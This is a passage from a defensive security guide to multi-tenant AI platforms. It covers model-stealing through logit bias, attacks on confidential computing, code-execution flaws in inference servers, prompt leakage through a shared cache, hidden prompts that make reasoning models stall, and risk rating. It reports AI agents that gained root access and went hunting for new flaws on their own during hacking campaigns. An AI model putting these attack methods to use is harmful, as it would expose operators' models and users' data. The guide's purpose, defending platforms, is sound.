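The researchers worked with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, and the researchers chose not to extract the last layers of the three newer models.

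The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it contains about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total, which is not enough to run the model. A model's width is a useful clue to its overall size, which companies often keep secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove logit bias, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. It can also refuse requests that both use logit bias and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Or it can let customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores, which Carlini and colleagues say would stop the attack while keeping some of the feature's uses.

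Adding random noise to the scores is less effective at hiding the width. Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* and found the correct width at every noise level, although the errors in *W* grew in proportion to the noise.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to deeper layers. Khilar, an independent researcher, argues that a new technique would not remove the obstacle. In another toy model, 87.5% of the parameters in one deeper layer could change without affecting any answer, so an attacker couldn't work out their values from the answers.

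I wouldn't rely on this as protection. So many parameters had no effect because the toy model's inputs were confined to a small part of the space the layer could handle. A thief also doesn't need the original values if other values produce the same answers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous than distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. At present, distillation looks like the bigger threat to a served model because it can copy useful abilities without recovering any parameters.

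### Reading memory while the model runs

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect the parameters once a program has decrypted and loaded them. An administrator who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can normally read a running program's memory.

Encrypted execution, also called confidential computing, is meant to prevent this leakage. The main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can start and stop the virtual machine but can read only encrypted data from its memory. The accelerator also needs protection, because the parameters spend most of their time there. NVIDIA's H100 blocks outside access to its memory, and data travels encrypted between it and the main processor.

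The tenant also has to make sure that the model's key goes only to a machine with these protections on. Suppose that tenant A wants to serve its finished model this way:

1. A encrypts the model file and gives the key to a key service that the platform's operator doesn't control. The operator receives only the encrypted file.
2. The operator starts a protected virtual machine with accelerators attached. As in measured boot, the hardware records checksums of what it loads.
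3. The program in the virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for the model's key. The service replies with a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The main processor and the accelerators produce signed reports of their checksums. The processor's report also includes the random number and the temporary public key.
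5. The key service verifies the signatures with the chip makers' certificates and compares the checksums with a list that A has approved.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the protected virtual machine can decrypt it and load the model.

The list in step 5 needs the most care. If A approves a program that writes crash files to an ordinary disk, the platform will run it and the parameters will end up on that disk. Encrypted execution also doesn't stop an approved program from leaking the model's last layer through its public interface, and it doesn't close every side channel.

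In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on this kind of protection. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers could work out secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. Two related attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted older DDR4 memory.

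Stealing a signing key is worse than reading one server's memory, because the attacker can use the key to sign a false report from an unprotected machine, and the key service will then release the model's key in step 6. The researchers also showed that this could undermine NVIDIA's attestation for accelerators, which depends on a trustworthy main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, which is consistent with their published terms. But tenants often pay for encrypted execution because they don't fully trust the operator's staff, and some of those staff can open the servers.

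Encrypted execution is still useful because it stops remote administrators and intruders who have taken over the hypervisor. But the tenant should also ask for locked racks and records of who opened them. The key service can accept reports only from processors whose identifiers A has registered in advance. An attacker would then need the signing key of one of those processors and couldn't use a key from a server bought elsewhere.

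### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Work it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files with the tenant's own keys | Reading from stolen disks, discarded disks and backups | Anyone who is allowed to decrypt the model | Restarts, if the key service is down |
| Fewer accounts that can read the files | Copying by most employees | The remaining accounts, and intruders who take them over | Debugging and research that need the full model |
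| A cap on outgoing traffic | Quick copying over the network, whoever does it | Disks that someone carries out, and slow or highly compressed transfers | Outside backups and moves to another site |
| Encrypted execution with attestation | Reading of memory by remote administrators | Physical attacks, and leaks by approved programs | Debugging, performance measurement and software updates |
| Restrictions on logit bias and probabilities | Cheap recovery of the last layer | Distillation | Customers' control over what the model writes |

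Tenant A should first encrypt the files and limit read access to a short list of accounts. Together these measures cover most of the 30 copies and barely slow down training. Losing the key would make every checkpoint useless, so A should keep a second copy of it in a separate place and require two people to approve its use. A should add the cap on outgoing traffic next, once the backups have their own route. Encrypted execution can wait until A serves the model on machines whose administrators it doesn't trust, or wants to reach one of RAND's higher security levels.

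A thief would need to copy less data from Tenant B, because only its fine-tuned version is private. If B used a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, the secret part may be a file of only a few hundred megabytes. At 10 megabits per second, a 200-megabyte file would leave in under three minutes, as Ding's documents would. A cap on transfer speed therefore does almost nothing to protect B, and limiting which people and programs can read the file matters much more.

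## Attacks on model serving

Tenant D's business is answering requests from strangers, so it can't keep them out. Anyone with an account can send its inference servers text, images or links to files, and the servers process requests from many people together on the same accelerators. Some attackers use their requests to try to take over a server. Others only want to learn what another user typed or slow the service for everyone else.

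### Batching and the key-value cache

The accelerators have to read all the model's parameters from memory to generate one token. Suppose one copy of D's 70-billion-parameter model runs on four accelerators, which together read 14 terabytes per second. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so each step takes at least 10 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 100 tokens per second. If the server puts 100 users in one batch, it still reads the parameters only once per step but generates 100 tokens.

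Older servers kept every request in a batch until the longest answer was finished. Current servers use continuous batching, which can replace finished requests with waiting ones after any step.

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer of the model. Its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

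If D's model has the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes of cache, or about 0.33 megabytes. With 100 gigabytes of accelerator memory left for the cache, one copy of the model can hold about 305,000 tokens. That is enough for 150 conversations of 2,000 tokens, but only four of 64,000. The server also reads the caches of all running requests in each step, so a full cache lengthens the step from 10 to about 17 milliseconds.

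A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. This is called prefix caching, and it saves a lot of computation when thousands of prompts begin with the same instructions.

### Code execution on inference servers

A large inference server consists of several programs, including a web front end, a scheduler and a worker for each accelerator. Many servers pass messages between these programs with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that has a convenient function for receiving Python objects. The function uses pickle, so anyone who can send it a message can run code on the machine.

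Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. Oligo's researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in inference servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Modular, vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

Meta and Modular responded by replacing pickle with safer formats, and NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on each message. According to Oligo Security, vLLM fixed the flaw by making a safe, newer engine the default in place of the vulnerable one. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none.

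The pattern continued in 2026. In March, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported two more cases in SGLang. It published further reports on SGLang in May (*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026) and July (*SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem*, 2026). LMDeploy, another inference server, had the same problem. It checked a message's type only after pickle had processed it, according to Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026). OffSeq's threat feed entry *CVE-2026-26210* also lists KTransformers up to version 0.5.3 as affected.

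On 30 July, CERT/CC published six further SGLang flaws, none of which had a patch at the time. Besides code execution, one flaw could reveal the server's API keys, the secrets that identify accounts. If the operator had set no API key, another flaw let a remote attacker make the server send out all the model's parameters, so the attacker would not need to reconstruct the model through queries.

NEAR AI, an SGLang user, has since confirmed a break-in. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker ran code on one of the company's inference servers in November and downloaded account details of about 100 users. For part of 8 November, the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses encrypted execution, which doesn't protect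 requests from an attacker inside the approved program.

NVIDIA's Triton server had a different weakness, which Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes as a chain of three steps:

1. An attacker sends an oversized request. The error message reveals the name of a private memory area that two of Triton's own programs use to communicate.
2. Triton lets customers register a shared memory area to speed up transfers. The attacker registers the private area under its leaked name, and Triton doesn't check who owns it.
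3. The attacker can now read and change the internal messages through normal requests, and can use this to take control of the server.

Attackers could use the chain without logging in. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07 in August 2025 and published a bulletin covering more than a dozen Triton flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) reported that there was no evidence of attacks at that point. D can block the registration feature at its gateway without losing functionality, because shared memory is useful only to a program on the same machine.

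An error message also made vLLM's most serious flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-22778, easier to exploit. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that attackers can't predict them. When vLLM received an invalid image, its reply contained a memory address, which cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight (NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*). A malicious video could then exploit a flaw in the video decoder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) warns that requiring an API key didn't prevent the attack, because one route processed the video before checking the key. Only servers with a video model were vulnerable, and Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks at the time of its report.

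Other flaws can be exploited only if the operator loads a malicious model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes one in which, for two families of models, vLLM ignored the operator's setting against running a model's own code. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another in which Python's optimised mode removed a safety check. Operators therefore can't rely on the server's settings alone when checking a new model file.

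| Software | Flaw | Exposed if | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 | Multimodal generation is on | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | It loads a malicious model and uses the reranking endpoint | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | It serves a video model | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-41523 | It loads a malicious model in Python's optimised mode | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
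| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-33626 | It accepts links to images | Up to 0.12.2 | 0.12.3 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Prefill and decode run on separate machines | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 | 0.16.0 |

The SGLang versions come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that a working demonstration of the second LMDeploy flaw is public.

The first LMDeploy flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker send requests through the server but not run code on it. When a user sends a link to an image, the server fetches it, and vulnerable versions would fetch any address, including internal ones that the user couldn't reach directly. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attempt to exploit the flaw on one of the company's decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. In eight minutes,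 the attacker tried to reach the cloud provider's credential service and several database ports, and called a function that can disconnect the machines doing prefill from those doing decode.

The twelve-hour figure is a little misleading because the advisory had been on the project's own page since 18 April, so the attacker may have had three and a half days. Sysdig also has a commercial interest, since it sells software that detects such attacks. But a monthly update would have been too late in either case.

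An assessor can test for most of these flaws without attacking anything. The assessor can scan D's inference servers from another tenant's server and from the internet, and list every port that accepts a connection. Users should be able to reach only the gateway. The assessor can then compare the installed versions with current advisories and ask which optional features are on, since many of the flaws affect only one feature. In SGLang, the assessor should also check that the setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` is off, because CERT/CC found it on by default in July.

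The most useful warning sign is an inference server doing something it never needs to do, such as starting a command line or connecting to a database. D's servers only need to connect to their model store, the log server and each other, so the operator can block all other connections and investigate each blocked attempt. If D accepts links to images, a separate machine without credentials can download the images.

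### Prompts that leak through a shared cache

Prefix caching gives attackers a timing signal. If a server reads 10,000 prompt tokens per second, caching the first 2,000 tokens of a prompt makes the answer start 0.2 seconds sooner, a difference anyone can measure over the internet. An attacker who sends a guessed text and gets a fast reply can conclude that someone sent it recently.

Recovering an unknown prompt is harder because the attacker has to guess it piece by piece. vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so the attacker must guess a whole block correctly before the response arrives 1.6 milliseconds faster. Normal variation in network delays can hide a difference that small.

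*I Know What You Asked* (Wu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes a clearer signal in SGLang. SGLang matched prompts against its cache token by token, and when several requests were waiting, it first ran those with the longest cached beginning. The attacker sends a group of requests that start with the part of the victim's prompt recovered so far, each with a different next token. The request with the correct token matches one more token than the others, so its answer comes back first. The attacker repeats this for each following token, using a language model to suggest likely candidates.

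The researchers tried this with an attacker who knew the template of the victim's prompt, one who knew what the victim had filled in, and one who knew neither. The method depends on good guesses, so it is much more likely to reveal the name of an illness in a standard form than a random password. It also works only if the victim's text is still in the cache and the server is busy enough to have a queue.

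In 2024, Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching by sending a prompt from one account and timing the response to a prompt with the same beginning from another. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared the cache between customers. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them about the findings. The test shows only that a customer could confirm a guess about another customer's prompt, which is a smaller leak than reading unknown text.

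Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak. Chu and colleagues report in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) that separate caches increase the time before the first token by up to 38.9%. They propose a faster system that keeps sensitive text in private caches and shares the rest.

The extra compute and memory D needs for separate caches depend on how much its users' prompts have in common. Suppose every conversation begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. With separate caches, the server must process these instructions again for each user. For 100,000 users per day, that takes 5.6 hours on four accelerators and costs about $44. The effect on memory is worse, because if 100 users are active on one copy of the model, their private copies of the instructions take up 200,000 of the 305,000 tokens in the cache.

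D should therefore share the cache for the instructions and separate the cache for everything after them. The instructions are the same for everyone, so a fast reply reveals nothing about another user. Since version 0.9.0, vLLM has offered a simpler option, a cache salt, which is a secret value that the gateway adds to each request. Only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's cache. But the salt applies from the first block, so giving each user a different one would also stop them from sharing the cached instructions. D could instead use one salt per business customer and accept that people at the same company might learn something about each other's prompts.

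To check the separation, the assessor can repeat Gu's test with two accounts. The first sends 2,000 random words, and the second sends the same words a few seconds later. The assessor repeats this perhaps 50 times with new words and compares the second account's waiting times with those for words that nobody has sent before. If the second account's times are consistently shorter, the accounts share a cache. In the logs, an attack looks like many short requests from one account that differ only in their last few tokens, often with the answer limited to one token.

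A shared cache can also return the wrong content. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, an add-on that stores caches for vLLM. Versions up to 0.4.6 identified each image by a 16-bit number, which allows only 65,536 values. With about 300 images in the cache, there is an even chance that two have the same number. An attacker could prepare an image whose number matches another's, so that the model answers about the wrong picture. GitLab rates the attack as difficult and says it requires local access, but an assessor who treats the cache only as a privacy problem would miss this risk to integrity.

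### Crowding out other users

Under continuous batching, a long answer does harm by taking up memory, not by holding up the rest of its batch. Its cache grows with every token, and when memory runs out, vLLM normally interrupts the newest requests first. An attacker's early request therefore keeps running while vLLM interrupts requests from users who arrived later.

Attackers can make a model's answers much longer than usual. In *Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2025), Dong and colleagues built prompts that made models write answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal, using over 90% of the permitted length. Building these prompts requires access to the model's parameters, which anyone has if the served model is open-weight. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues targeted models that reason before they answer. They hid puzzles in web pages that a model might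 read while answering someone's question, which slowed the response by up to 46 times. The person who sends the request is honest, so blocking their account would punish the victim.

These figures measure only the manipulated request. The delay for other users depends on how much of the cache is free. On one copy of D's model, an attacker could send ten short prompts that each lead to an answer of almost 30,000 tokens. At 10 to 17 milliseconds per token, these requests would together fill 98% of the cache in nearly seven minutes, and the attacker could then start again. A limit of ten requests per minute would not stop this attack.

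D's gateway should limit tokens instead. For each account, it adds up the prompt length and the maximum answer length of all open requests, and rejects a new request if the total would exceed 15,000 tokens. The effect on one copy of the model would be:

| | Tokens | Share of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| An account at the limit | 15,000 | 5% |
| The ten long requests, without a limit | 300,000 | 98% |

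An ordinary customer can still hold seven conversations at once, but the attacker now needs 20 accounts to fill the cache. An account that stays at its limit all day uses 5% of four accelerators, which costs D $9.60. The gateway must also set a maximum answer length when a request doesn't state one, because otherwise it can't calculate the account's total. Customers with long documents will reach the limit, so D could give them a higher one on a separate copy of the model, where they can delay only each other.

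Software flaws can get around such a limit. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x that let attackers without an account exhaust the server's memory through the Nemotron-VL model.

The signs of exhaustion are a nearly full cache despite a normal number of users, frequent interruptions, and many answers that stop at the maximum length. To check the limit, the assessor can send the ten long requests to one copy that D has taken out of public use and measure how long a second account waits for its first word. Half an hour of testing costs $4.

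### Open servers and stolen keys

Many inference servers have no gateway in front of them. vLLM doesn't require a login by default, and neither does Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the same machine, but users often change this to reach it from other machines.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) says that a flaw in Ollama probably affects over 300,000 servers. This is the largest recent figure for affected servers. An attacker without an account could upload a malformed model file and obtain the contents of the server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

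SentinelOne and the internet scanning company Censys published a more careful count in January 2026. They found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, but far fewer were online at any one time. About 13% of the servers accounted for three quarters of the observations. Such a count can also include the same home computer several times if its internet address changes. In a smaller search in September 2025, Cisco found 1,139 servers, and only about a fifth of them had a model that answered. Some of the rest may have been decoys. Oligo's count of thousands of open ZeroMQ connections is even harder to interpret, because the researchers recognised ZeroMQ by its greeting, and many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ.

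Infections are a better measure of actual harm. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that the network company Lumen had tracked since April 2026. Most of the infected machines seemed to run AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama, and the malware used them to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers probably got into the LiteLLM servers through CVE-2026-42271, a vulnerability that had been fixable since April.

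LiteLLM is a tempting target because companies also use it as a gateway to other companies' models, so it stores the API keys for those models. CISA added two LiteLLM flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within a month. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes the first, which let attackers read the gateway's database through the field where users enter their key. The second, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with an account run commands on the server. Attackers didn't need an account if the server also had an old version of the web library Starlette, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

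LiteLLM version 1.83.7 fixed CVE-2026-42271 but was still vulnerable to two flaws that Check Point disclosed in October. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* explains that one of them let a user redirect the gateway's requests to another server. Those requests contain the API keys. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* adds that LiteLLM is part of many other products, so a company may be running it without having installed it separately.

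Thieves can use a stolen key themselves or sell access to it. In 2024, Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 per day if the thief used the whole permitted capacity in every region. Unless someone has set a spending limit, the charges can build up until the bill arrives at the end of the month.

D holds two kinds of keys, which need different protection. The gateway can store checksums of its own customers' keys instead of the keys themselves. It can still recognise a key a customer sends, but someone who steals the database can't use the checksums. This doesn't work for keys to other companies' models, because the gateway has to send those in full. D should set a spending limit on each of these keys with the company that issued it, and replace them all after any break-in at the gateway. Keys of both kinds also end up in logs, which is how two of NEAR AI's customers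 had theirs exposed.

A stolen key tends to show up as requests from a new country, at unusual hours or for models that the customer has never used. To find open servers, the operator can scan the platform's own internet addresses every day and send one request without a key to anything that responds. The scan should include developers' test machines. To check how quickly cancelling a key takes effect, the assessor can create a key, cancel it and keep sending requests with it. If some copies of the model still answer ten minutes later, a thief could also keep using a stolen key for ten minutes after it is cancelled.

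## Rating the risks and deciding what to fix first

ETSI's tables don't give the likelihood of each threat, and other official documents are not much more specific. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint analysis by the French cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and partners from 18 other countries, calls an attack on an AI system's hosting infrastructure "plausible and critical" but doesn't rate it against other attacks.

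To rate a risk, the assessor has to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness and how much loss that would cause. The assessor judges the likelihood from who can reach the weakness, what they are capable of, and whether attackers have exploited it before.

### Exposure and capability

On the invented platform, the assessor should count a weakness as exposed if any tenant can reach it, because every tenant is a local user. Checking only whether a machine is reachable from the internet, as people often do, is too narrow for a shared platform. For example, SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) describes CVE-2026-53362, a Linux flaw that lets a local attacker gain higher privileges or crash the system.

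Attackers' capabilities change faster than a system's exposure to attack. According to SC Media, AI agents reportedly used the same Linux flaw to gain root access in an OpenAI environment. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that an attacker in China used the language model DeepSeek to run part of a hacking campaign against more than 460 targets. When an attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, failed because of the target's restrictive settings, the AI agent looked for other flaws by itself. Palo Alto Networks, which investigated the campaign, says the system did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes.

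These were attempts, and the report doesn't give the number that succeeded. But an assessor who once rated an attack as unlikely because it took weeks of tedious work should rate it again.

### CISA's catalogue and EPSS

For known software flaws, the assessor can look up three public ratings, which measure different things:

| Rating | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | How severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone exploits it |
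| EPSS score | The chance that someone, somewhere, tries to exploit it in the next 30 days | The platform's own defences, and the damage |
| CISA's catalogue | Whether attackers have exploited it | How often, and against whom |

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue includes a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and there is a clear remedy, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that being easy to exploit is not enough. The catalogue is therefore short, with 1,414 entries in a September 2025 copy, less than 1% of all published flaws.

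A flaw's presence in the catalogue is strong evidence that attackers have used it, but its absence is only weak evidence that they haven't. Oligo reported attacks through Ray's disputed flaw in March 2024. Three months later, CISA's assessment in the CVE Program's record, *CVE-2023-48022*, still listed its exploitation status as "poc", meaning that demonstration code existed but CISA had recorded no attacks. In mid-2025, *Anyscale Ray*, a page from the security company Pentest-Tools, still listed the flaw as missing from the catalogue. The dispute may explain its absence, since Anyscale offered no ordinary fix, whereas the Ray flaw that does appear, CVE-2025-62593, had a fixed version. Field Effect (2026) warns that operators may overlook Ray because it is often installed as a Python package inside other environments, so the assessor has to search for it before rating either flaw.

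The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each published flaw and updates its estimates daily. It is run by FIRST, an international association of security teams, whose *Frequently Asked Questions* says that evidence of exploitation should override the score. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. In Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, EPSS's developers report that it scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. Empirical Security sells services based on EPSS, but the scores are free.

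Because EPSS scores are probabilities, an assessor can combine them. Suppose the invented platform has 40 unfixed flaws, each with a score of 0.02. If attackers choose their targets independently, the chance that someone tries to exploit at least one of them in the next 30 days is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{40} \approx 0.55.$$

EPSS counts attempts anywhere in the world, so this is not the chance of an attack on the invented platform. A 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, as summarised by Tenable, found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than one in ten organisations. A public gateway such as tenant D's probably gets more attempts than average, and an internal server fewer.

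In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells US federal agencies how to combine such evidence. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for fixing a flaw by four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed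 only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025.

The four questions also work for a private platform, as long as the first one covers tenants as well as the public. Otherwise, a flaw in the container toolkit would count as unexposed on every server.

Neither the catalogue nor EPSS helps with weaknesses that have no CVE identifier, such as a scheduler that accepts any priority a tenant asks for, a dataset folder that too many accounts can change, or an administrator who copies a model. The assessor has to rate these using tests, past incidents and the judgement of people who know the platform. It helps to ask each person separately for a low and a high estimate before the group discusses them, since the first number said aloud tends to influence everyone else.

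### The five-by-five matrix

Many organisations rate risks with a five-by-five matrix. The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for loss, then multiplies the two scores. High products fall in red cells and low ones in green.

Suppose that each probability band is 0.2 wide and each loss band is $2 million wide. The matrix then ranks these two risks in the wrong order:

| | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
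|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 0.21 | $4.1 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $0.86 million |
| Risk Y | 0.19 | $9.9 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $1.88 million |

Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. Y's expected loss is more than twice X's, but X gets the higher score because its probability and loss are both just above the bottom of their bands, while Y's are both just below the top of theirs. A score of 5 can stand for any expected loss from almost nothing to $2 million, and a score of 6 for anything from $0.8 million to $2.4 million.

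Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such mistakes come from the design of the matrix. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. If the more likely risks are also the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

For example, suppose a smaller matrix has only two bands for each rating, split at a probability of 0.5 and a loss of $5 million. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a loss of $1.5 million counts as medium because its probability is high. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of $3.5 million counts as low because both ratings are low. But the expected loss is $0.9 million for the medium risk and $1.4 million for the low one. AI platforms have many risks like these, such as frequent stalled jobs with small losses and rare model thefts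 with large ones.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem on when a matrix ranks risks in the same order as their expected losses. The lowest probability band goes down to zero, so even the cell for rare disasters contains risks with almost no expected loss. A matrix must therefore either colour this cell red and rank some trivial risks above serious ones, or never show a rare disaster in red.

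Cox also points out that the ratings are subjective, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives further examples of illogical rankings and recommends working with actual quantities. It describes a tool in development that does this with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it.

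Defenders of the matrix reply that it is a tool for discussing and sorting risks. Talbot (2018) says it keeps a workshop on track, gives some consistency and focuses managers on the highest priorities. The debate it provokes may be more useful than the rating. He agrees that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading results with it. In a reply to the critics, he accepts most of their findings but says they studied poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them.

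This is a fair defence of using a matrix in a meeting, but better information wouldn't have put X and Y in the right order, because the probabilities and losses in that example are already exact. The assessor can use a matrix to sort dozens of entries in an afternoon, then estimate the serious or disputed ones in dollars. The assessor should also make a dollar estimate for any entry with a very large loss, whatever its matrix score.

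### Five entries on the invented platform

The table rates one entry each from scheduling, isolation, training, parameters and serving. Every frequency and loss in it is an assumption. It also assumes that tenant A trains models all year and that each tenant already has its own servers.

| Entry | Assumed frequency | Assumed loss each time | Expected loss per year | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
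| Scheduling: a tenant claims high priority and evicts A's job | 12 to 120 times per year | $1,920 to $4,608 | $23,000 to $553,000 | $113,000 |
| Isolation: an intruder escapes from C's container and reaches other tenants through shared services | 2% to 20% chance per year | $250,000 to $3 million | $5,000 to $600,000 | $55,000 |
| Training: one of A's developers sabotages its training job | 1% to 10% chance per year | $110,592 to $737,280 | $1,100 to $74,000 | $9,000 |
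| Parameters: someone steals A's finished model | 0.5% to 5% chance per year | $2 million to $50 million | $10,000 to $2.5 million | $158,000 |
| Serving: an outsider exploits a flaw in D's inference server and takes users' data | 10% to 50% chance per year | $50,000 to $1 million | $5,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 |

The middle estimate is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high figures. An ordinary average would be pulled toward the high figure when the range is wide.

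Some inputs are better supported than others. The loss from an eviction is simple arithmetic. A saves a checkpoint every two hours, so it loses an hour of work on average, plus an assumed wait of 15 minutes to two hours. The losses from sabotage are the earlier figures for three days of undetected tampering and for a restart on day 20. The serving entry has the best evidence that attacks happen. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette among the additions to the catalogue in September 2026, but this doesn't show how likely an attack on D is. The loss from a stolen model is close to a guess, because A would still have its own copy and the loss would depend on what the thief did with the stolen one.

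By the middle estimates, theft of A's model comes first, followed by eviction, isolation, serving and sabotage. But all five ranges overlap, and some small changes in the assumptions alter the order:

- **The value of A's model.** The middle estimate assumes a loss of $10 million. If the loss is below about $7 million, eviction moves into first place.
- **The number of evictions.** The middle estimate assumes about 38 per year. With one per month, the expected loss falls to about $36,000, and eviction drops from second place to fourth.
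- **The damage from sabotage.** The table counts only wasted accelerator time. If the saboteur plants a backdoor and A releases the model, the loss might be $10 million instead. At the same middle probability of about 3%, the expected loss would then be $316,000, and sabotage would move from last place to first.

The relative ranking of the isolation and serving risks is not meaningful, because their middle estimates are only $5,000 apart and the top of each range is at least 100 times the bottom.

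It makes sense to spend the next day of work checking the assumption that could change the order most. Counting last year's evictions in the scheduler's logs takes an hour and may narrow that range considerably. The logs don't show what A's model is worth, but A's managers can say what they would lose if a competitor had it.

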